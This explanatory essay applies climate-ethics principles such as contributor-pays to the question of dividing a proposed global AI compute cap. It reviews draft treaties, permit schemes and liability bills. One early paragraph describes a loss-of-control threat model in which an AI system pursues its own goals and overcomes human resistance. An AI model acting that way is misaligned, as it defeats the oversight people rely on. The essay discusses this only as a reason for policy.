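# Should those who created frontier AI risk get smaller shares of a global compute cap?

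## A limit on AI computing power and three principles for who should pay

A compute cap is an international limit, proposed for safety reasons, on the total computing power that the world may hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers see a real chance that the most capable AI systems will cause a catastrophe, and because those systems need enormous amounts of computing power, a cap would slow their development. No such cap is in force. If states agreed on one, they would have to decide how much of the total each state or company could have. They could apply a principle from the ethics of climate change, where many philosophers hold that those who caused a problem should bear the burden of dealing with it. A few companies and a few states, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, so under this principle they might deserve smaller shares than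 they would otherwise get.

Little has been written on this exact question. The principles come from climate ethics, and the accounts of the risks and proposed limits come from writing on AI. Neither field has worked out how to apply the principles to AI, and that step needs more care than either body of work does on its own.

### Compute and the risk behind the cap

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a system's internal settings, often hundreds of billions of numbers, to fit large amounts of data. Compute can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, or in chips. A common unit for counting chips is the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of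 Artificial Superintelligence*, rate the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second and put the price of sixteen at about $500,000.

The largest installations hold many such chips. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion and it needed as much power as 250,000 households. If the trends of that time continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would cost $200 billion. According to Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), training a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10^27 FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros.

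Frontier AI risk is the chance of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. People could misuse these systems, for instance to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks on a large scale. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues its own goals and can overcome human resistance. One state's advances could also undermine another's military deterrent and tempt a state to strike first. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider loss of control the gravest danger because humanity might never recover from it.

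The risk estimates collected in the paper are high. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. These figures are judgements, since no such disaster has happened, and the paper argues for a halt. Still, the case for a cap requires only a serious risk, and several leaders of the top AI companies say there is one.

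A cap limits compute rather than the danger itself because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, whereas compute can be tracked. Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) points out that cloud companies already track chip use by the hour. The weakness of this measure is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that pace, after three years a run of fixed size would achieve what took 27 times as much compute at the start. A cap therefore becomes looser over time unless somebody keeps lowering it or, as Scher and colleagues propose, also restricts research on algorithms.

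### Thresholds that bind everyone alike

A limit on compute doesn't have to create shares to divide. A training threshold, for example, caps the compute of any single training run at the same level for everyone. Two draft treaties set this kind of limit, although the title of one suggests a different kind.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing or using any AI system trained with more than a set amount of compute, initially 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty's parties would review the cap at least once a year, because Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improve.

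The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, though its unit is based on operations on 16-bit numbers and Miotti's on 32-bit ones. It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and it forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could hardly use a permitted private cluster to get around the ban.

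The ceiling is low by current standards, at about a thousandth of the figure Bornstein and Bedi give for a state-of-the-art model. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near but not at the frontier, took about four times the permitted amount.

Both ceilings apply to each run separately. A country with a hundred times as many chips as its neighbour faces the same limit per run, and the ceilings would allow it to carry out a hundred times as many runs. Neither ceiling sets a total that could be divided into shares (a share is the part of a compute cap that one state or company may hold or use).

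The burden, which is what an actor gives up because of the limit, would still fall unevenly. A country without a frontier developer would lose little, while the leading companies would have to stop their main line of work. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. Neither draft presents these losses as repayment for anything. Miotti's draft imposes identically worded obligations on every state party, and its article on sharing the benefits of safe AI calls for global distribution without mentioning who created the danger.

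The MIRI draft even gives the leading AI countries a privilege. The United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that no agreement on AI would work without these two countries. The draft does deny some chips to some states, since only parties to the agreement may own or operate hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This restriction depends on whether a state has joined, regardless of what it did before.

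### Caps with something to divide

There are shares to divide only when the limit applies to a total. The fullest example is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a recommendation in the form of a story that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. These chips then go to data centres that each side can inspect.

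*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the economic part of Plan A directly. Under the plan, countries cap their total production of robots and compute. Companies buy permits to build either one at auction and can trade them afterwards. The state distributes the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Plan A lets production grow fourfold each year, and the American limit reaches 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032. Under a cap this generous, even a small share could give its holder at least as much compute as it has now.

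Plan A has to divide compute between countries and then between companies. Companies would buy permits for their share, which favours today's leaders because they have a lot of money. Since companies would pay for what they take, Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. But the charge applies only to what a company builds next, so a newcomer pays the same price per permit as the firm that started the race. The two great powers would be treated equally, with the ceiling on how capable AI systems may be rising for both at the same time and at the same rate. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the systems and part of the wealth. Neither account makes a country's allowance depend on its part in creating the danger.

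Christoph models the proposal on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for their runs. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and their assessment would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no figures for the cap or the multipliers, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it needs permits for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as many. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity.

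Here a developer's responsibility for present risk, not its past conduct, affects what it may do with its permits. A company that behaved recklessly for years and then reformed would get the favourable rate, while a careless newcomer would not. Christoph also writes that "Compute is not harm" and warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with carbon.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system too, but for other ends. They want to reward efficient computing, reduce the emissions from data centres and give academics and small companies a better chance against the giants. Preventing a catastrophe is not the purpose of their market. Their survey of carbon trading is still useful, because it describes what regulators actually do when they have a cap to divide. Many of the leading schemes give allowances away free, and one common rule for doing so is grandfathering:

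A = γ × H

A is a company's allowance, H is its past emissions, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks everyone's allowance over time. If the same formula were applied to compute, a company that used four times as much as its rival before the cap would receive four times as much under it. Benchmarking, the other common method, bases the allowance on a company's current output and an efficiency standard.

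None of the allocation rules in these proposals gives anyone a smaller share because of past responsibility for the risk. Grandfathering, which bases shares on past use, does the opposite by giving the heaviest users the largest shares. Designers of compute markets borrow from carbon markets, so they could adopt grandfathering along with other rules without anyone having argued that the heaviest past users deserve more.

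### Three principles from climate ethics

Climate philosophers have worked on a similar problem for decades, and *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* (Mittiga, 2019) finds that they have largely converged on three principles, all of which can apply beyond climate. The contributor-pays principle, usually called "polluter pays" in climate debates, holds that those who caused a problem should bear the burden of dealing with it, in proportion to their contribution. The beneficiary-pays principle assigns the burden to those who gained from the activity that caused the problem, whether or not they took part in it. The ability-to-pay principle assigns it to those who can bear it most easily, whoever caused the problem.

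The same actors often owe something under all three principles, which makes the differences easy to miss. Suppose a laboratory built dangerous models for years and went bankrupt, a bank never trained a model but grew rich by using them, and a wealthy oil state has no AI industry. The laboratory owes something under the contributor-pays principle, and the bank does under the beneficiary-pays principle. The oil state owes something only under the ability-to-pay principle, which would probably require something of the bank too.

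Mittiga lists three climate duties: cutting emissions, helping people adapt to the warming that still occurs, and compensating them for losses that neither prevents. A compute cap imposes a burden in compute or money. The size of that burden depends on the baseline, the starting allocation against which losses are measured, such as present holdings or equal shares per person.

Mittiga also separates two versions of the polluter-pays idea. A present-oriented version charges for current emissions, as a carbon tax does, while a backward-looking version charges for accumulated past emissions. Christoph's multipliers resemble the present-oriented version, with risk in place of carbon. The argument that leading states and companies should get less because of what they have already done relies on the backward-looking version. Mittiga reports that critics have strongly objected to that version, partly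 because many historical polluters are dead and many did not know what their emissions would do.

### The argument for smaller shares

The contributor-pays principle, when applied to a compute cap, leads to an argument with five premises. "Leading states and labs" means the states, mainly the United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

1. Those who cause a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it.
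2. Creating a risk is causing a problem in the relevant sense.
3. The leading states and labs created frontier AI risk.
4. They have no adequate excuse.
5. A smaller share of a compute cap is a fitting way to bear the cost.

Therefore, the leading states and labs should get smaller shares.

None of the works above makes this argument, which combines a principle from climate ethics with claims about AI. The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. The following sections examine each premise.

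The opening principle is intuitive, but philosophers justify it in different ways, and the justification affects how widely it applies. The second premise has no exact counterpart in the climate case. Greenhouse gases have already warmed the planet, whereas the catastrophe a compute cap is meant to prevent has not happened and may never happen. Claiming that the leading states and labs created the risk also requires some way to divide responsibility among governments, companies, chip makers and customers.

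Those who created frontier AI risk might plead excusable ignorance, the defence that they could not reasonably have known their conduct was dangerous. They might instead cite competition. For example, Scher and colleagues report that Musk has explained his own part in the race by saying that it would happen without him.

The last premise is easy to overlook because "they should pay" and "they should get less" sound so alike. But people can usually pay what they owe in money. A company could finance safety research or compensate poorer countries and keep its full share of compute, and the contributor-pays principle alone would not rule this out.

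Even if one of the premises fails, the leading states and labs may still owe something. Many of them have gained from AI and could afford to pay, and the beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles apply even to those who did not cause the risk. But these principles also concern who should bear costs, so a defender of smaller shares would still have to explain why the payment should be in compute.

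## Why those who cause a problem should pay for it

The argument for smaller shares starts from the premise that those who cause a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it. Few people would dispute this in small matters. Caney's *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) gives the example of someone who spills rubbish on the street and so should clean it up. Climate change is a harder case because emissions have built up over more than two centuries and many of the people who produced them are dead.

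### Three rules called "polluter pays"

"Polluter pays" is a rule of economic policy as well as a moral principle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, recommended it in 1972 and again in 1974. A factory that dumps waste in a river leaves people downstream with costs that aren't included in the price of its goods. Under the economic rule, the factory has to pay those costs, so it has a reason to pollute less. The rule can work wherever regulators can identify a cost and charge it to the activity that produces it, even if the factory has done nothing wrong. Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, points out that this rule is only forward-looking. The factory owes nothing for waste it dumped before the rule came in.

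People who think that past polluters owe something need a different rule. One candidate is compensation for wrongdoing, as in tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Legal Planet's *Responsibility for Historic Harm* (2018) explains that the general test is negligence, which means the defendant failed to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable risk. A defendant who never considered the harm can still be liable if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. This rule requires much more than the economic one: a harm, a link between the harm and the defendant's conduct, and a fault.

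The other candidate is strict responsibility, under which causing the harm is enough to make someone responsible for it. Shue defends it by separating responsibility from punishment. Many owners of coal-burning factories could not have known what carbon dioxide would do to the atmosphere. Shue thinks it would be unfair to punish them by demanding double or triple damages, but not unfair to hold them responsible for the damage they did. Otherwise someone else has to deal with it, and expecting another person to clean up what you broke is treating them as a servant.

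Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, thinks that strict responsibility asks too much of the person who pays. He imagines someone who treads on a spot and so harms people on the other side of the globe, with no way of knowing it. Making that person pay seems unfair. It seems less unfair if the person also gained from the step, so Caney would charge blameless contributors only if they benefited, and only in line with the benefit. That makes strict responsibility easier to accept, but it also makes payment depend on the contributor's gains, which the contributor-pays principle was supposed to leave out.

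### Why past polluters might owe something

Parents everywhere teach their children to clean up their own mess. Shue argues that this teaches children not to make messes that are more trouble than they are worth. It is also fairer, because otherwise the person who made the mess keeps the benefit while someone else cleans up. Shue argues that this creates an inequality the others never agreed to, and that to restore equality they may demand that the offender take on extra burdens in future, at least as large as the unfair advantage. In the climate case, industrialisation made the rich countries rich, but the damage affected everyone.

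One objection is that poor countries gained too, for instance from modern medicine. Shue answers that they mostly paid for what they received, often by borrowing, so rich countries can't count those gains as repayment.

Shue wants the argument to rest on common sense, without any controversial theory of justice. But it assumes that the polluters' advantage was unfair, and Caney points out that nobody can say how unfair it was without deciding how much each party was entitled to emit.

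Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, has an answer to that. Everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, wherever and whenever they live, and countries that took more than an equal share in the past should get less in future. Neumayer first calculates each country's historical emission debt:

D = the sum, over past years, of (E − p × W)

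E is the part of the country's emissions from a given year that is still in the atmosphere, W is the same quantity for the whole world, and p is the country's share of world population in that year. The country's allowance for a future year is then:

A = q × T − D / N

Here q is the country's share of world population in an agreed base year, T is the world's emission target, and N is the number of years over which countries settle their debts. D shrinks over time as gases leave the atmosphere.

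In an example with invented numbers, two countries with equal populations make up the world. One is responsible for 80 units of the gas now in the atmosphere and the other for 20. Equal shares would have been 50 each, so the first country has a debt of 30 and the second a credit of 30. The world may emit 10 units a year, the countries settle up over ten years, and no gas decays in that time. Each year the heavy emitter gets an equal share of 5 units minus a repayment of 3, which leaves 2, and the light emitter gets 8. Grandfathering would give the heavy emitter 8 and the light emitter 2 if their emissions in the base year were also four to one. Neumayer spreads the repayment out because settling the debt in a single year would give the heavy emitter an allowance of minus 25.

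Neumayer's rule directly reduces a country's share for its past overuse, which Shue's principle doesn't do by itself. The heavy emitter could still buy permits from the other country, and Neumayer expects countries to pay this way.

Neumayer gives three reasons for the rule. First, warming depends on gases that have accumulated over a long time, so counting only current emissions would ignore the physics. Second, the OECD countries have accepted the polluter-pays principle. Third, equality of opportunity requires that people in poorer countries, or in later generations, get the same use of the atmosphere as those who came first.

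The appeal to the OECD is weak if Shue is right that its rule covers only future pollution. The argument rests mainly on equality. Neumayer says that historical accountability doesn't depend on blame, or even on knowing that one has caused harm, and the formula indeed measures overuse of a common resource. The formula therefore fits only problems in which people have used up a limited resource to which they had equal claims.

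The rule would be expensive for rich countries. Neumayer cites an estimate that a 16.5% cut in global emissions by 2020 would cost them $119 billion with grandfathered permits and $914 billion with equal shares per person, before their shares are reduced for past emissions. Some critics conclude that no rich country would ever sign such a treaty. Neumayer replies that political resistance doesn't make a principle wrong, and suggests that poor countries accept a compromise for now in return for a commitment to equal shares later.

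### From the emitter to the damage

Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, describes a "contribution to problem" principle, under which each state should bear a share of the burden that matches its share of the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, so far as it is responsible for them. Page derives this from three general ideas: agents are responsible for what they do or cause, polluters should bear the costs they impose on others, and a state can be responsible for what people and companies do within its borders. Someone could accept the first two ideas and still deny that a state is responsible for what its factories emit.

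Page thinks the principle has strong intuitive support but doubts that it fits climate change. Responsibility for an outcome usually requires an identifiable harm and victim, and a way to trace the harm to a particular agent. Greenhouse gases mix evenly in the air, so a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from, and nobody can trace a particular flood to one state's emissions.

Researchers have closed part of this gap. Saad, in *Attribution for Climate Torts*, argues that scientists can now attribute specific climate damage to human emissions. Mintz-Woo (2023), in *Compensation Duties*, cites research that traces most historical emissions, other than those from land-use change, to a surprisingly small number of companies and public bodies. But the emitters are still connected to the damage only through a stock of gas to which everybody adds.

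Caney applies the polluter-pays principle to polluters as a group, so nobody has to match each emitter with its own victims. Together they caused the warming, and each owes a share of the total cost in proportion to its emissions. This version still requires a record of what each one emitted. According to Caney, the European Union's 2004 directive on environmental liability expressly rejects it.

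### Contributors who have died

The longer ago a problem began, the fewer of those who caused it are left to pay. Emissions rose throughout the nineteenth century, and Caney concludes that the contributor-pays principle can't cover that period, because making descendants pay means charging people who didn't cause those emissions. But according to data Caney cites, half of the carbon released into the atmosphere by fossil fuels and cement production since 1751 was released after the mid-1970s, so the gap is smaller than the long history suggests.

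Shue answers that people alive today are connected to the earlier polluters through the benefits they inherit. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect far better medical care, food and schooling than a child born in Bangladesh that year, in large part because Belgium had industrialised. Neumayer likewise argues that people who accept the high living standards made possible by past emissions should also take responsibility for the side effects. Caney objects that this reply departs from the contributor-pays principle. The Belgian child polluted nothing, so if the child owes anything because of a benefit, it is under the beneficiary-pays principle.

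Another reply treats states as agents that outlive their citizens. Britain emitted in the nineteenth century and still exists, so if it pays now, the polluter is paying. The same goes for a company that has survived several generations of managers. Neumayer compares this to how most young Germans seem to accept that they are accountable as a people for Nazi crimes, although nobody can justly blame them as individuals.

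In 2005 Caney rejected this reply as unfair to the people who would have to pay. They had no say in the old decisions, might strongly disapprove of them, and don't normally inherit their grandparents' debts. Caney compares two families. Several generations ago, one sent a son to Eton, an elite private school, and the other sent its son to an ordinary school. Caney thinks it would be bizarre to give a child of the first family a worse education now to even things out.

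Caney's later handbook chapter, *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, is more open to collective responsibility. In it, the objection about dead polluters still holds if only individuals can be responsible, but if groups can be, Britain can pay for what Britain emitted. Mintz-Woo reports that defenders of the objection are still unconvinced, because they think a group's duties ultimately rest on individuals' duties and end with them.

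The comparison with Eton is less convincing for states and companies than for families. A state repays bonds that it issued before many of its taxpayers were born, and a company honours contracts that its former directors signed. New citizens and shareholders take on part of these obligations without having voted for them, and few people find that bizarre. The objection is also weak when the decisions are recent and the people who made them are still in charge.

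A state can also disappear. Page notes that wars, secessions and changes of regime may leave no clear successor to the state that polluted. Neumayer would charge new states, such as those that emerged from the Soviet Union, for emissions from their present territory, using population or national income as a guide where records are missing. Neumayer also suggests starting the count in the twentieth century, but Page objects that nobody would then pay for earlier emissions.

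Polluters who are alive today could pay the whole bill. No innocent person would then have to pay, but these polluters would be paying for other people's emissions as well as their own. Caney thinks this goes against the spirit of the principle, which is that people should pay for the harm they themselves did.

### Contributors who are poor and harm that nobody caused

Some contributors are alive but can't afford to pay. In 2006 China emitted about 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and the United States about 5.8 billion, so on totals alone China would have owed more for that year. But Americans emitted 19.3 tonnes per person and the Chinese 4.7, and living standards in China were much lower. Caney would not make people pay if paying kept them from a decent standard of living.

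Poverty may only delay a polluter's duty to pay. Caney describes a poor country that pollutes heavily and then becomes very rich for unrelated reasons. Once the country can afford to pay for its pollution, it seems that it should.

Another way to protect the poor is to exempt a basic level of emissions. Page discusses a proposal from the charity Oxfam, which calculated that every country could emit two tonnes per person each year without causing 2°C of warming. Only emissions above that level would create a duty to pay. But this would have excluded about 12 billion tonnes of emissions in 2010, which warm the planet as much as any others.

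Part of a problem may have no human cause. In 2001 the UN's panel of climate scientists attributed most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activity, so some of it may have been natural. If only contributors had to pay, nobody would have to protect people from the natural part. Caney finds this untenable, because a drought or flood does the same damage to its victims whatever caused it.

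Caney uses the term "Remainder" for climate change caused by natural processes, earlier generations' emissions, and the legitimate emissions of the poor. He argues that the wealthy should deal with it, under a version of the ability-to-pay principle. The 2005 article also makes the most advantaged responsible for costs that polluters refuse to pay. The contributor-pays principle still has a large role, since it applies to people who have emitted more than their fair quota since 1990.

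Page, like Caney, doesn't think contribution alone settles what anyone owes, but combines the principles differently. Ability to pay determines which states are exempt, perhaps 58 of the poorest, with 980 million people. Contribution then sets what each remaining state owes, and past benefits raise or lower that amount. Page objects that Caney never explains why contribution should come first and ability to pay should only fill the gaps.

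### Critics of historical responsibility

Some critics think obligations shouldn't be based on past conduct at all. Weisbach (2010), in *Negligence, Strict Liability, and Responsibility for Climate Change*, argues that the usual fault-based theories of tort can't support climate obligations. Defenders of these obligations would have to rely on strict liability, give up the connection that tort theory normally requires between injurer and victim, and accept undesirable effects on the distribution of wealth. Even then, they could justify only a one-time payment for harm, not a continuing duty to cut emissions, because countries' relative emissions change over time.

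If Saad is right about attribution, the connection between injurer and victim is now easier to establish. The point about a one-time payment is harder to answer, and it matters for anyone who wants to base a smaller share on a past contribution. A debt of a fixed size is eventually settled, so a permanently smaller share would need some other justification. Neumayer's formula allows for this by ending the deduction after the agreed number of years, when the country returns to an equal share.

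According to Rabett's blog post *Guilt, Culpability and Responsibility* (2012), Weisbach and Eric Posner argue in their book *Climate Change Justice* for a relatively narrow treaty that would limit emissions without redistributing wealth or correcting past injustice. Someone could support such a treaty and still believe that rich countries owe poor ones a great deal and should pay it in some other way.

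### One burden or justice as a whole

In his handbook chapter, Caney distinguishes three views on whether a treaty on one problem should leave other questions of justice aside. Isolationists choose a principle for climate burdens without considering anything else, such as who lacks food or health care. Moderate integrationists also have a principle for climate burdens but let other considerations modify it, just as a court might base a speeding penalty on the driver's speed and still make allowances for a medical emergency. Strong integrationists, including Caney, have no separate principle for climate. They add climate burdens to all the other benefits and burdens people have and apply a general theory of justice to the total.

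Isolationists could appeal to the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that different goods call for different principles. Medical care, for example, should go to those who need it, and education to those with the ability and interest. On this view, climate burdens might have their own principle too. Caney replies that emissions don't belong to a separate area of life. Hospitals and schools both use energy, so any decision about who may emit is also a decision about health and education.

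There is also a practical case for isolation, because governments disagree deeply about global justice and may never reach a climate agreement if they have to settle everything else first. Caney answers that widening a negotiation sometimes makes agreement possible. Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer when the talks covered finance and substitute technologies as well as the harmful chemicals.

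Caney also argues that the contributor-pays principle itself supports integration. The principle seems to assume that people should answer for their choices, but this is fair only if they had a fair share of resources and opportunities to begin with. Someone who burns coal because they have no other way to cook is in a different position from someone who flies abroad for a weekend. Integration can also reduce what a rich contributor owes. A wealthy country that already pays for a lot of development might have to do less about climate change than an equally wealthy country that doesn't.

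Strong integration is difficult to put into practice. If Caney is right, nobody can fully work out what a country owes for one problem without a theory of global justice, and governments don't accept any such theory. Moderate integration is less ambitious and already allows an exemption for the poor, so it may be enough for a rough division of costs.

### Conditions for applying the principle to a new problem

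These philosophers were writing about the climate, and none of them lists conditions for using the contributor-pays principle elsewhere. But their arguments imply that anyone who applies it to a new problem, such as how to divide a compute cap, would have to show several things:

1. The contributors still exist. If they are states or companies, there is a good reason for their present members to take on the debt.
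2. It is possible to measure how much each of them contributed, at least roughly, even if nobody can trace particular harms to particular contributors.
3. There is some fair level of use, or of risk imposed on others, and the contributors went beyond it.
4. They were at fault, or it is fair to make them pay without fault.
5. Paying would not push anyone below a decent standard of living.
6. The debt has a limit, and its size takes account of what the contributors already do or are owed in other areas.
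7. Some other principle covers the costs that contributors didn't cause or won't pay.

A claim for compensation also requires a harm. On Page's account of responsibility for outcomes, a raised risk is not enough if it has no identifiable victim and nobody can trace it to a particular agent.

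## Whether creating a risk counts as causing a harm

Climate change has already done damage, so officials can try to put a price on it, as Vermont is doing now. According to Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont's Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025), the state relies on attribution science, which estimates how much emissions raised the likelihood of a particular heatwave or flood.

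Nobody can calculate a similar bill for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. The smaller kinds of damage AI has done aren't the reason for a cap. The second premise of the argument for smaller shares must therefore be that people can owe something for creating a danger, even if no disaster follows.

### A drunk driver who hits nobody

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices the car. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam, but whether she also harms him is a separate question. He gets home uninjured, unafraid and no poorer, so it is hard to say what he has lost.

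The answer matters because courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, as Adar and Perry note in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023). If morality worked the same way, Beth would deserve blame and perhaps a criminal conviction but would owe Adam nothing.

According to an essay in Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues instead that exposure to risk is itself a harm, equivalent to "outcome harms" such as physical injury. On this view, Adam was worse off for a few seconds because he was less likely to survive the evening. The essay also discusses an objection from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. If the laws of nature fix everything in advance, Beth's car was always going to miss and an observer who knew all the facts would have seen no danger to Adam, so the "risk" only reflects what people didn't know. Finkelstein replies that this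 matters only if outcome harms are the only kind that call for compensation. This reply blocks the objection but doesn't explain what Adam lost.

Scheuerman (2013) also argues that risk is not harm and that courts shouldn't treat it as harm. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, reaches a similar conclusion about frequentist risk, meaning the proportion of similar cases in which harm follows. If torts and crimes require harm, Adler argues, imposing this kind of risk should be neither a tort nor a crime. Frontier AI has no such frequency because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, only expert opinions such as those Scher and colleagues collect. A developer could argue that it has imposed no risk of any known size.

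Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends the philosopher David McCarthy's suggestion that compensation rests on a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. Whether this is right makes little financial difference for ordinary risks. Suppose each of 1,000 drunk drivers has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs $1 million. Courts could charge $1 million to any driver who causes an injury, or $1,000 to every driver. Either way, each driver pays $1,000 on average. The choice matters much more when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would leave nobody to collect the money.

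Some philosophers argue that people have a right not to be put at risk, which could hold even if risk isn't itself a harm. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie version of this right, which other considerations can outweigh. An absolute right would forbid almost everything, since even a sober driver puts other people at some risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this problem: counting only risks above some threshold as violations, or allowing people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. It finds practical problems with both and concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

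But an exact threshold may not be necessary in extreme cases. An activity with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone would expose every living person to that chance of death. A rule strict enough to forbid Beth's drive would surely forbid the activity too, provided the estimate is roughly right.

Another approach treats the harm as a loss of freedom. A landmine takes away a safe path across a field even if nobody steps on it. This approach doesn't fit Adam's case very well, because he never changed his route. It fits better when people know about a danger and have to avoid it.

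### Paying for damage and paying for precautions

Suppose someone keeps a tiger. If it bites a neighbour, the owner owes compensation. The neighbour might instead spend $5,000 on a strong fence that the tiger never comes near. There is then no injury to compensate, but the neighbour is $5,000 poorer because of the tiger, so it seems fair for the owner to pay for the fence.

This second debt doesn't depend on Finkelstein's thesis. The neighbour loses $5,000 whatever the tiger does later, so the debt doesn't depend on a bite, even if that loss is itself a harm and the debt therefore requires harm.

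None of these philosophers applies the distinction to a compute cap, but a cap resembles the fence. States and companies that give up compute under it lose something now because of a danger that others helped to create. If the cap works, there will be no catastrophe to compensate anyone for, but it would be strange if that success meant those others owed nothing for the compute given up. Climate policy already includes spending on precautions. Cutting emissions, the first of Mittiga's three climate duties, prevents future warming. The Vermont Legislature's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* can pay for projects that avoid or moderate damage as well as ones that repair it.

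A debt for precautions arises only if the danger is real and the precaution is reasonable. A neighbour who builds the same fence against a house cat can't expect the cat's owner to pay. So anyone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible will reject the debt in the case of AI, whatever they think about Beth and Adam.

The cost of the precaution also limits how much the leading states and labs owe. If a cap cost the rest of the world $50 billion, they would owe at most that much, even if the catastrophe would have cost trillions. They could owe fairly little, because the leading companies would themselves bear much of the burden of a strict limit. But other countries might lose a lot if the cap later prevented them from building an AI industry.

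Past conduct matters less for AI risk than for climate change. A model that a company ran for a year without incident and then deleted is no longer dangerous, whereas much of the carbon dioxide emitted that year is still in the air. Past AI development can create a duty to contribute to today's precautions only if something dangerous remains from it, such as trained models, published methods or a race that others have joined.

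### Charging developers after a disaster

Several proposals would make AI developers pay once their systems have done damage. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published in July 2026, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that are powerful enough to cause such harm. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The harm can result from one event or build up over twelve months.

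Under this bill, developers would owe the amount of the actual damage, and nothing for a near miss. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions.

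Making companies pay for harm after it happens gives them little reason to prevent the largest disasters. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts can't extract more than a company has. If a company has $500 billion, it loses the same amount whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. Victims may also struggle to trace their losses to a particular system. Someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

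In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier companies cover whatever the responsible company can't pay. Each company's share depends on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from measures such as compute and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurer charges banks. Suppose a disaster causes $1 trillion of damage and the responsible company can pay $400 billion. A rival that accounts for a third of the other companies' combined riskiness would owe a third of the remaining $600 billion, or $200 billion. Companies would then have a reason to watch each other. But Friedman also cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and even the whole industry might not be able to pay for a disaster on that scale.

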